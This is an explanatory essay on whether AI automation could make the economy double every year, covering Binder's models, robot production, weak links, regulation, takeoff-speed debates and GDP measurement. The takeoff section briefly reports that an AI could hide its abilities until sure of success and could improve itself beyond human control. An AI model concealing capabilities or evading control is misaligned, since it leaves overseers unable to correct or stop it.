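The maximum rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries, and at present it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. To estimate how long the change would take, Binder models a planner who decides how much each industry invests but can't let consumption fall below its present level. The model uses a simpler version of the 2017 tables, with 71 industries. In it, electricity generation doubles in about four years, and again in another two.

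Industries grow at very different speeds in this model. Machinery and metals double within months, because they start small and the rest of the economy can divert plenty of resources to them. Electricity grows more slowly, since the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats electricity as the best single indicator of the economy's overall size, because every industry needs energy. By the third doubling, the economy is close to the mix of industries that grows fastest.

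Suppose an automated sector starts from nothing, grows at a rate of 0.6 per year by reinvesting all its output, and receives a fixed share of today's GDP as additional annual investment. If it gets 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, it matches the existing economy's capital stock in about four and a half years. If it gets only 0.1%, it takes about twelve and a half years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays that point by only eight years because most of the growth comes from the sector's own output.

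Binder expects the boom to raise the prices of physical goods in the short run, because investors would compete for machinery and builders. More people might work in factories while the boom lasted. The expected price rise partly supports one reader's point about an earlier analysis, *The Industrial Explosion*, that fully automated factories would still need energy and raw materials, and that a surge in demand would send their prices soaring. But high prices would also make it profitable to expand mines and power stations, and the input-output model already includes the capital needed to do so.

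Later in the series, Binder drops the assumption that robots would work by 2017 methods and arrives at the doubling time of four to eight months. Companies could do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. They could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

Automated industry could also go back to older methods. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per unit of output. With free labour, the methods of 1947 would allow growth more than twice as fast as those of 2017. For example, if robots did the work in both, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and much more equipment. Binder is most confident about removing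 what only human workers need, which by itself gives a growth rate of about 0.88 a year with delays included. The higher figures depend on comparing goods across decades and guessing how far engineers could cut the durability of equipment.

Energy may limit how quickly automated industry can double. Another reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar panel takes time to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If that takes a year, a solar-powered economy can't grow faster than a continuous rate of 100% a year, even if all its energy goes into making panels. Its doubling time would then be at least eight months, so it could double in a year but not in four months. Others replied that this limit comes from current panels, not physics, since duckweed, a small water plant, can double in a few days using sunlight.

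### Estimates based on robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how long a population of robots would take to double once AI could control them well. One estimate compares the value added by American manufacturing in 2022, about $2.6 trillion, with the $5.4 trillion of physical capital it used (the note prints "bn" for both, evidently by mistake), which implies a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to make the capital two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

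The note gives less weight to its other method, which starts from a robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night, as productively as the best workers, might do six times as much. It would pay for itself in about five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and a robot population that doubled so quickly would constantly need new factories. Including the cost of those factories lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, and using cheaper AI labour to make the robots brings it back to about one.

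The manufacturing calculation is essentially the one-industry formula with different data, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting it, so its agreement with Binder's result is not independent confirmation. At one point they say real-world doubling times are likely to be "a few years", and they note that the last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high.

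Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to begin before there are many robots. AI could guide human workers through their tasks, which they guess could raise physical output about tenfold. In this estimate, workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as office staff change jobs. That doubling is doubtful for the world as a whole. As a commenter on their note observed, manual workers already far outnumber office workers globally, so there may not be enough people to double the manual workforce quickly.

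Over time, experience in production would make robots cheaper. In most industries with data cited in the note, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times. The note estimates that robot costs would halve after one to five doublings, and that the robot population would then grow twice as fast. It suggests that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but a rat needs only food, while an industrial economy also has to produce steel and computer chips.

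A study of current factories gives a better idea of the first few years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because the numbers are tiny and customers mostly buy humanoids for research or publicity. Manufacturers make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and production has been doubling only every eight years.

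Past surges in demand suggest how quickly factories could expand production. American production of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the surge in the Second World War, which raised that factor to 2.8. In the cases judged most comparable, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock would make production of robot arms, drones and other established kinds of robot double every 10 to 16 months. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West, though refitting a car plant can be quicker. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

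Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but precision reducers are scarce. These are the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière's standard humanoid has six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year. That is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times 2025 production, even if no other machines used them. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

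Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped suddenly at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Binder's transition model reaches about 20 million robots in its fourth year, which is broadly compatible with the upper half of this range. So today's robot industry does not rule out the start of Binder's path, although it would have to expand several hundredfold within a few years.

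### Chips, buyers and likelihood

Even input-output tables with 400 industries average many products together, so a shortage of one component, such as reducers, can go unnoticed. Some readers of Binder's series think advanced computer chips could be another example. Chip factories take a long time to build and start up, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits may be especially hard to produce in larger numbers.

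Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips account for only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions. If chip factories take longer to build than others, the economy can compensate by building more of them at once. That works better in an economy already set up for growth than in the first few years, when everyone would be waiting for the same few suppliers. Binder hadn't studied the question in detail, and he accepted that there could be a shortage his tables don't show.

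Binder also says that growth could be much slower if AI systems needed a thousand times as much computing as his central estimate. On his figures, the hardware to replace one worker costs about $3,300. At a thousand times that, or $3.3 million, the hardware would take more than 45 years to pay for itself if the worker earned $70,000 a year. He expects this to be temporary, because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly. But the one-year doubling could not happen until costs had fallen far enough.

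Another objection is that there might not be enough buyers. Companies invest because they expect to sell something, and it is hard to see why people would want twice as many cars every year. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is about three and a third doublings, so at one doubling a year this demand would last a little over three years. That is enough for a one-year doubling if poorer people can pay for what they need, which the calculation doesn't address. Once that demand was met, growth would depend on new kinds of goods, or on purchases that have no natural limit, such as weapons in an arms race.

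The calculation also doesn't show that anyone would choose to grow this fast. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about the series. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who reposted it there commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". Binder argues in his article that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be hugely profitable. If one American state banned the robots, he argues, the factories would go to another, and if the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, some other country would be tempted to build them.

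This argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives rather than the input-output data, and it is much less certain than the arithmetic. Governments might regulate heavily, or voters might prefer to consume more of the output. The data support a narrower conclusion, that physical production would not limit growth to a few per cent a year if machines could do all the work it needs. Binder describes the standard forecast of slow growth as a prediction that full automation will not happen, and accepts that it may be right.

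## What if some work cannot be automated or sped up?

Binder's doubling time of about a year assumes that machines do all the work production needs. Many economists doubt that they will. Even a few tasks left to humans could become weak links, essential tasks that limit total output if they improve slowly. Charles Jones gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart because a rubber seal failed. Whether weak links would prevent a one-year doubling depends on how much work still needs humans and whether people who lose their jobs to machines can help do it.

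### One human task in twenty

Suppose people do all the work in an economy, and machines then take over tasks that make up 95% of its costs. Let M be the output of those tasks and H the output of the tasks that stay human, with both equal to 1 at the start. With a constant elasticity of substitution, total output is

Y = (0.95 · M^ρ + 0.05 · H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below one, ρ is negative, and M^ρ gets closer to zero as M grows. So if the machines' work becomes free and unlimited, the first term disappears, leaving

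Y = 20^(σ/(1 − σ)) · H

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise at most 20-fold. This is like a job done in steps, where eliminating 95% of the hours lets workers finish 20 jobs in the time that one used to take. With an elasticity near zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions and output can't rise at all, just as free flour makes no more cakes if the number of eggs stays the same.

These limits assume that the other 95% of workers stay idle. If they all move into the remaining tasks, H rises to 20, and every limit becomes 20 times as high.

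| Elasticity between tasks | Highest output if freed workers stay idle | Highest output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | No increase | 20 times (4.3 doublings) |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times (1.9 doublings) | 72 times (6.2 doublings) |
| 0.5 | 20 times (4.3 doublings) | 400 times (8.6 doublings) |

The table shows limits on how much the economy can produce, and output can double in a year several times before reaching most of them. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the machines' output doubles every year. If freed workers move to other work, total output reaches about 31 times its original level after five years, nearly a doubling a year, and still grows by 43% in the ninth year. If they stay idle, output rises by 90% in the first year and 83% in the second, but by only 37% in the fifth.

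Much more work would have to stay human to rule out even one doubling. With an elasticity of 0.3, the remaining tasks would have to make up about 20% of costs if workers couldn't move into them, and 62% if they could. The 62% figure is based on the optimistic assumption that retrained workers would do these tasks as well as the people who do them now, and would have the tools they need.

As the machines' work gets cheaper, the human tasks take up a growing share of total spending. The economist William Baumol gave the classic account of this pattern, known as cost disease. A barber cuts hair no faster than decades ago, but barbershops have to raise wages to keep staff who could earn more elsewhere, so haircuts become more expensive compared with factory goods. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report, gives the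 example of a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with one combine harvester. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent, because food became so cheap.

Computers have followed a similar path. Their share of American business income rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if the elasticity were below one. The decline shows that computers complement the work they can't do, but we can learn little from it about how much work AI will be unable to do.

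The elasticity between tasks matters a great deal. Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that it would rise to four times its current level. They used the same formula, but Jones's answer implies an elasticity of about 0.37, while Davidson assumed two-thirds. Neither let the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, which would double both answers, to three and eight times today's income. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour run from about 0.3 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks is probably lower, because those estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines. Davidson's figure is therefore near the top of the plausible range.

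### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use American data to estimate how much weak links have held back growth so far. In their model, production needs a fixed set of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. But within any one task, a machine can fully replace a person, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines can therefore take over a task completely while the tasks that people do still limit output.

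When a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain in productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Productivity growth then has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline includes growth from people getting better at particular tasks and from every other source except better machines. The machines' lead is how much faster they improve than people do. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1% a year and a lead of at least 3.6 percentage points. Multiplying the lead by capital's average share of income, 35%, and adding the baseline gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches actual productivity growth.

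They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become very cheap. Capital's share of income, which was actually 42% in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvement in machines would have made hardly any difference. At least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared, or at least 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

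This result depends on how quickly automation spread, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list between 100 and 150 essential tasks for each industry and judge how automated each one was at various dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In the January 2026 version of the paper, they warned that this use of ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their results and that the numbers were likely to change. In the March version, they called it a "heroic measurement".

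The warning is justified. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for how much growth would have been lost if automation had been frozen. Their headline result has also changed. In January they put the loss at "essentially all" productivity growth, but Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. The general conclusion that improving the same few machines would not have sustained growth seems more secure than any of these percentages.

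To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including some in research, so growth speeds up. The January version assumes that automation continues much as before. Its projected output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19% higher in 2060. The March version lowers the 2060 figure to 13%, with growth reaching just 2.5% a year by 2075.

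In another simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, so growth would first have to pass 100% a year. In newer runs that Charles Jones presented in May 2026, growth in this scenario reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about another of his talks, gives 2040 as the date for 13% growth and 0.2 as the elasticity.

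In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do some of the work, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at a given task. If machines eventually take over all the work, growth explodes. But when automation continues at its historical pace, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not show whether an explosion was coming.

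### Slow automation or a sudden change

Binder argues that a few tasks machines can't do would matter little, because people who lose their jobs to machines can do them. If one task in 20 still needs people, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. This is the table's figure for an elasticity near zero, so it already assumes the strictest case, in which doing more of some tasks can barely make up for a shortage of others. He thinks that by the time the economy has grown 20-fold, AI will probably be able to do the remaining tasks too.

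He also argues that many of the usual examples don't affect how fast industry can grow. Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks likely to stay human for decades includes caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring has much to do with building factories. An economy could double its machines and power stations while kindergartens stayed as they are, though people would value the extra output less.

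Moving workers at this speed would be hard. If the remaining human tasks are needed in fixed proportion to output, output can double only if the number of people doing them doubles. If 5% of the workforce does them at first, another 5% would have to retrain in the first year, 10% in the second, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. The first doubling would take more than three years only if less than 1.7% of the workforce could retrain each year. Retraining could be that slow for work such as high-voltage wiring, which takes years to learn, but this is less likely for work that an AI could guide a beginner through.

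Jones and Tonetti's model also lets freed workers move, and this is one reason it can explain past growth. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, they do more of each. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human work each year, and the machines' own output is plentiful, total output grows at

g = x/(1 − σ)

Jones and Tonetti estimate that x has averaged about 1.7% a year since 1950. With an elasticity of 0.3, that allows growth of about 2.4% a year.

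The disagreement with Binder is therefore mostly about speed. With the same elasticity, automating 95% of human work allows output to rise 72-fold, or a little more than six doublings. At the historical pace this would take about 175 years, with output doubling every 28 or 29 years. If it took 20 years, output could double about every three years, and if it took five, about every ten months. The average doubling time would stay above three years only if weak links stretched this transition over more than about 18 years. These are the fastest rates the human tasks would allow, and a shortage of machines could slow growth further.

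In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to the weight economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor traces the disagreement to how general AI's abilities will be. He expects robots able to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks the slower simulation implies that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later, and that this difference explains nearly all the disagreement about growth. The arithmetic supports that explanation but not his date for the robots. He gets the date by extrapolating from the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, which is weak evidence about physical work.

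The same question recurs in *The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of the 2023 review of explosive growth. Clancy compares research to an assembly line. If machines do half the steps instantly and the workers on the other steps can't help one another, the line still moves at the speed of the slowest step. If the freed workers retrain for the remaining steps, it moves twice as fast. But if automation frees 1% of workers each year while each discovery takes 1% more work than the year before, progress stays steady. In this account, explosive growth requires machines to take over tasks much faster than they have so far, or to take over all of them.

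Clancy also points out that growth has not sped up, even though rising wages have long rewarded anyone who could automate the remaining work and research spending has grown. Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth probably has to come from faster or complete automation, but he expects AI to bring both. He argues that in the past, engineers had to design a new machine for each small part of production, and firms had to reorganise around it. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and developers can improve it by buying more computing power. The history Clancy cites is a good reason to expect gradual automation from tools that each do a few things, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can learn almost any job, since no earlier machine could.

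Some of Besiroglu's numbers are optimistic. He says output could rise ten- to a hundredfold even if AI can't do a quarter of all tasks. Under the formula above, if freed workers move to the tasks AI can't do, a tenfold rise requires an elasticity of about 0.4 and a hundredfold rise about 0.7. At 0.3, output can rise only about sevenfold. He also says that for the sceptics to be right, automation would have to take something like a century. But a tenfold rise over 20 years is growth of only 12% a year, and a hundredfold rise is 26%. A transition of two or three decades would be slow enough to prevent one-year doublings for most of that time.

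### Regulation, adjustment and waiting

Even if machines could do all the work, governments might not let them. Clancy mentions planning permission, environmental assessments, drug trials, and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers. Benjamin Jones expects professionals to resist losing their jobs, and doubts that governments would quickly replace their own staff, who often belong to powerful unions. Restrictions on professional services would slow growth in GDP more than growth in industry, because an economy can build steelworks without AI lawyers, but limits on land, power and construction would affect industry directly.

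Davidson, like Binder, replies that places that allowed automation would outgrow those that didn't. If part of the world doubled its output every year while the rest grew by 3%, world output would double within three years, provided the fast-growing part started with more than about 13% of it. The United States and China each produce more than that. Even if only 1% of the world economy allowed full automation, world output would double in a little over six years, and again in less than two. To keep doubling times long, regulation would therefore have to cover nearly the whole world and stay in force. The calculation assumes that the fast-growing part can get every resource it needs, which would be difficult if the rest of the world refused to trade with it.

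Besiroglu adds that the cost of training an AI system of a given ability falls by about 60% a year, so hobbyists could soon afford to train systems that only large companies can afford to train now. Enforcing a ban might then require surveillance on an unprecedented scale. This argument is more convincing for software than for industry, since a government can easily find a steelworks and refuse to connect it to the grid. Governments can also act quickly against software. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, within days of its release. In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine arguments against explosive growth and thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but they left open how strongly governments would regulate AI.

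Rapid growth would also make existing equipment and skills obsolete. Benjamin Jones points out that the change from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and pilots, and left few uses for stables and coach drivers. At 30% growth a year, output per person would be about a thousand times higher after 25 years, and he doubts that the world could replace its capital so many times. But obsolescence would have to be very fast to slow growth much. If 5% of capital wears out each year, an economy that produces a dollar of output a year per dollar of capital and invests three-quarters of that output doubles in about a year. For doubling to take three years, more than half of all capital would have to wear out or become obsolete every year.

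That would be extreme for an economy that mostly builds more of the same factories, as in Binder's calculation, but it is more plausible if growth has to come from a succession of new technologies. Benjamin Jones finds sustained annual growth of 30% hard to imagine, but says a limited period of it, such as a decade, is more plausible. A decade at 30% would multiply output 14-fold, almost as much as four one-year doublings, but in ten years rather than four.

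Davidson replies that large gains could come without new infrastructure, for example from AI doctors, tutors and engineers that advise people everywhere. He notes that some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while the world average is about $10,000, so raising everyone to that level would multiply output a hundredfold using existing products. Benjamin Jones answers that poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and insecure property rights, and that Davidson doesn't explain how AI would solve these problems. Davidson argues that countries are also kept poor by a lack of skills, which AI could supply more directly.

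Firms also take time to adopt new technology. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005. Binder expects AI workers to spread faster, more like newly arrived skilled workers than like a new kind of vehicle, and notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. Slow adoption would delay the start of rapid growth, but to keep later doubling times above three years, it would have to continue industry by industry for about two decades, as in the calculation for weak links.

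Some things take time however many workers or machines there are. Crops need a season to grow, and Benjamin Jones observes that adding self-driving cars doesn't get anybody to their destination faster and may cause more traffic. Freed workers can't help with these weak links, so the lower limits in the table apply. If such links make up 5% of costs and the elasticity is 0.3, output can rise only 3.6-fold unless somebody invents a way around them. But most of Clancy's and Jones's examples concern what people consume rather than what factories need to produce more factories.

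Construction is the main delay for industry. If an economy could grow at a rate of 0.79 a year without delays, the average time between using materials and starting production would have to exceed five years to push the doubling time above three years. For an economy without fossil fuels, which could grow at 0.45 a year without delays, just under three years would be enough. Waiting for a permit slows growth less than waiting for a half-built factory, because it doesn't tie up materials and firms can apply early. A cap on the number of permits would restrain growth much more.

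A drug trial takes time even if AI designs it in an afternoon, and Benjamin Jones notes that if testing an AI's theories required a bigger particle collider, the results would take years. Besiroglu suggests that researchers could run many experiments in parallel, such as testing a hundred rocket designs together instead of one a year, and replace others with simulations. Clancy finds this speculative, and parallel tests wouldn't help with experiments that have to be done in sequence.

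Slow experiments couldn't prevent Binder's doubling, because his calculation assumes no new technology after automation. They could delay automation, for instance if robots had to learn each trade at the pace of an apprentice. They would also matter much more if his figures for industry were far too high. With today's saving rate and output per dollar of capital, output would grow by only about 3.3% a year from full automation alone, and technology would have to improve by another 20% a year for output to double in three years. Slow experiments could easily keep progress below that, since productivity has been growing by about 1% a year.

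Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to add up, with different ones slowing different industries. He doesn't claim that any one of these obstacles would be enough by itself. On Binder's figures, clean energy, construction delays and consumption of half of output together gave a doubling time of about three and a half years, though none would do so alone. That is still growth of more than 20% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

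If AI could do most or all human tasks, Clancy saw a 10% to 20% chance that the economy would grow at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu started at 65%, and by the end of the debate he thought anything between 25% and 75% was reasonable.

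## Would slower doublings come first, and would GDP record them?

If obstacles to automation are removed gradually, the world economy should go through slower doublings before it doubles in a year. In 2018, Paul Christiano made this idea testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expected a doubling within eight years before the first one within two. Researchers call growth that follows this pattern a "slow takeoff" and growth that doesn't a "fast takeoff". Even a slow takeoff would include four years of growth averaging about 19% a year, six times the recent rate.

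### Whether weaker AI would speed up growth first

Christiano argues that people will build weaker AI before they build AI powerful enough to double the economy in a year, because a worse version of a machine is easier to build. The weaker AI would still be very useful, so companies would deploy it and growth would rise. He expected AI that could support 50% annual growth to arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could support 100%. He also argues that if one company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, another could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a less powerful AI that would still transform the world, and made huge profits in the meantime. Christiano originally gave a 30% chance that his prediction would fail.

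Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, thinks world output will stay close to its usual trend until that happens, because regulation and slow adoption will keep weaker AI from affecting it much (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he notes, and approvals take most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. Governments could also raise output enormously by opening their borders and letting people build more houses, but they don't, and Yudkowsky expects them to obstruct AI house builders in the same way. He thinks an AI able to overcome such resistance quickly would also be able to improve itself beyond human control, leaving no time for a four-year doubling.

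Yudkowsky also argues that a slightly worse machine can produce drastically worse results. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to less than a twenty-thousandth of its starting level if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. He thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold, going from mediocre to excellent in a month or even an hour.

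Human evolution might be an example of such a threshold. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but have built almost no technology. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas companies will try to make AI useful at every stage. Scott Alexander compares the timescales in his summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The change from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans took about 7 million of the last 500 million years of evolution, and the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and Christiano's reply persuaded him not to put much weight on it.

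The summary also describes how steady progress could go unnoticed. Suppose an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 might produce a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 would transform society. An AI that planned to act against people could make the change look even more sudden by hiding its abilities until it was sure of success.

These arguments are about AI capability, but increasing output also takes time. In Binder's model of the transition, AI can do all the work, but electricity generation still takes about four years to double. Even a sudden jump in capability could pass Christiano's test if the AI had to expand production by building ordinary factories and power stations. Yudkowsky expects AI to bypass these by designing molecular machines that build what it needs. If such machines are impossible or take years to develop, his argument gives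 much less reason to expect a one-year doubling without a slower one before it.

### Past accelerations

Researchers at AI Impacts checked whether earlier accelerations would have passed the same test. For each doubling of world output in n years, they looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than 4n years. Their *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 BC to 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 BC to 4000 BC, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. At the pace of growth just before that period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

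Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, which was nearly another exception. It had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years, partly because it fell between 1100 and 1300. But it had doubled over a slightly earlier period of similar length, so a slower doubling did come first.

The Industrial Revolution also passes the test, which supports Christiano because it is by far the best documented of these accelerations. The earlier of the two exceptions coincides with the beginning of farming, for which output estimates are sparse and uncertain. If those estimates are right, a large enough change in how people live can fail the test. With so few cases, history is only weak evidence that slower doublings would come first.

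### When AI output triples every year

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that a smooth acceleration in AI output can also fail the test, because AI might add very little to the economy until shortly before it dominates. A reply, evidently by Christiano, considers the simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output.

Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.012. Total output therefore grew by a factor of 2/1.012, or about 1.98, in the four years before the one-year doubling, just short of the factor of 2 needed to pass the test.

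More generally, if AI output multiplies by m each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1/(m − 2) times human output. The table shows how much the result depends on m.

| Yearly multiplication of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth of total output in the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.85-fold |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98-fold |
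| 4 | 0.5 | 1.50-fold |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.12-fold |

If human output stays constant and AI output doubles each year, total output never quite doubles within a year. A four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling only if AI output grows by a factor of less than about 3 a year. If human output grows 3% a year, that limit rises from just under 3 to about 3.2. AI output could then triple each year, and the economy would still grow about 2.2-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling.

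Christiano thought AI's economic output was growing by more than three times a year when he wrote the reply, but he expected several things to slow the transition down. People and AI might be better at different work, so that together they produced more than the sum of what each could produce alone. For example, if H is what people could produce alone, A is what AI could, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, total output is

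Y = H + A + 2√(HA)

If A triples every year, total output easily passes the test, because it grows about fourfold in the four years before its first one-year doubling. Christiano gives perhaps a 30% chance that having AI do short tasks while people do long ones would be enough to make the transition clearly slow. Another commenter expects the benefit of combining people and AI to be small enough for forecasters to ignore. Christiano also thinks that shortages of computers and other capital would slow AI progress. He finds it plausible that investment in AI will be growing more slowly by the time AI can transform the economy, because spending is already so large, but he can also imagine that growth speeding up as that point approaches.

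But a much larger share of AI workers than of human workers might do AI research. If half of all AI workers did, research could speed up when AI was equivalent to millions of workers, long before it was equivalent to billions. AI output could then start to grow much faster while it was still a small part of the economy, as in the bottom row of the table.

Christiano now gives a 40% to 50% chance that the prediction will fail, but mostly on paths close to the dividing line. He gives less than a 10% chance to the kind of abrupt jump Yudkowsky expects. He thinks the prediction will probably hold if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI can transform the economy. If revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions by then, the result may depend on how people value investments in AI. Some reasonable measures of output would probably show a slow takeoff and others a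 fast one, depending especially on how they value research done by AI.

### What real GDP would record

Real GDP is not a count of the things an economy produces. To calculate its growth, statisticians weight the growth in each good's quantity by the good's share of spending:

growth of real GDP = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a good accounts for 20% of spending, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to GDP. Statisticians update these shares as spending changes, a method called chain-weighting.

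Suppose the output of physical goods doubles every year, and these goods account for 25% of spending at first. Changes this large are easiest to add up in log points, or hundredths of a natural logarithm. A log point is about 1% for small changes, but a doubling is 69.3 log points. In the first year, physical goods add 0.25 × 69.3, or about 17 log points, to GDP. As they become abundant, their prices fall and people spend a larger share of their money on other things. Once physical goods account for only 5% of spending, another doubling adds just 3.5 log points. If everything else grows by 2 log points a year, GDP growth falls from about 21% a year to 5.5%, even though physical output still doubles every year.

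If the elasticity of substitution between physical goods and everything else were one half, the share would fall this far in less than three years. This is a version of the weak-link problem, in which slowly growing goods come to dominate spending.

The choice of prices can matter even more. Suppose physical output doubles five times with the same elasticity, while the output of everything else stays constant. The economy grows almost ninefold when measured at starting prices, but only 1% at final prices. Chain-weighting gives 32%, and this figure could never exceed 33%, however many more times physical output doubled.

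Binder does not convert physical output into GDP because of the collapse in prices. Valuing all output at the starting prices would avoid this problem but could produce absurd results. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the example of turning the oceans into orange juice. At the old price of juice, GDP would be astronomical, but people would have gained only free orange juice.

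However, GDP would record more of an industrial boom if people kept investing in it. GDP includes new machines and factories as well as consumer goods, and heavy investment could keep capital goods' share of spending high even as each machine became cheaper. If capital goods made up half of spending and their output doubled every year, they alone would add about 35 log points, enough for GDP to grow by 41% a year. For measured GDP to double in a year, measured output in the other half would have to grow rapidly too.

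Official figures can also miss output altogether. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they understated American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they left out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Better accounting could correct an error like this, but not a deeper problem that Trammell describes, which is that measured growth depends on the order in which things happen as well as on what people have at the beginning and the end.

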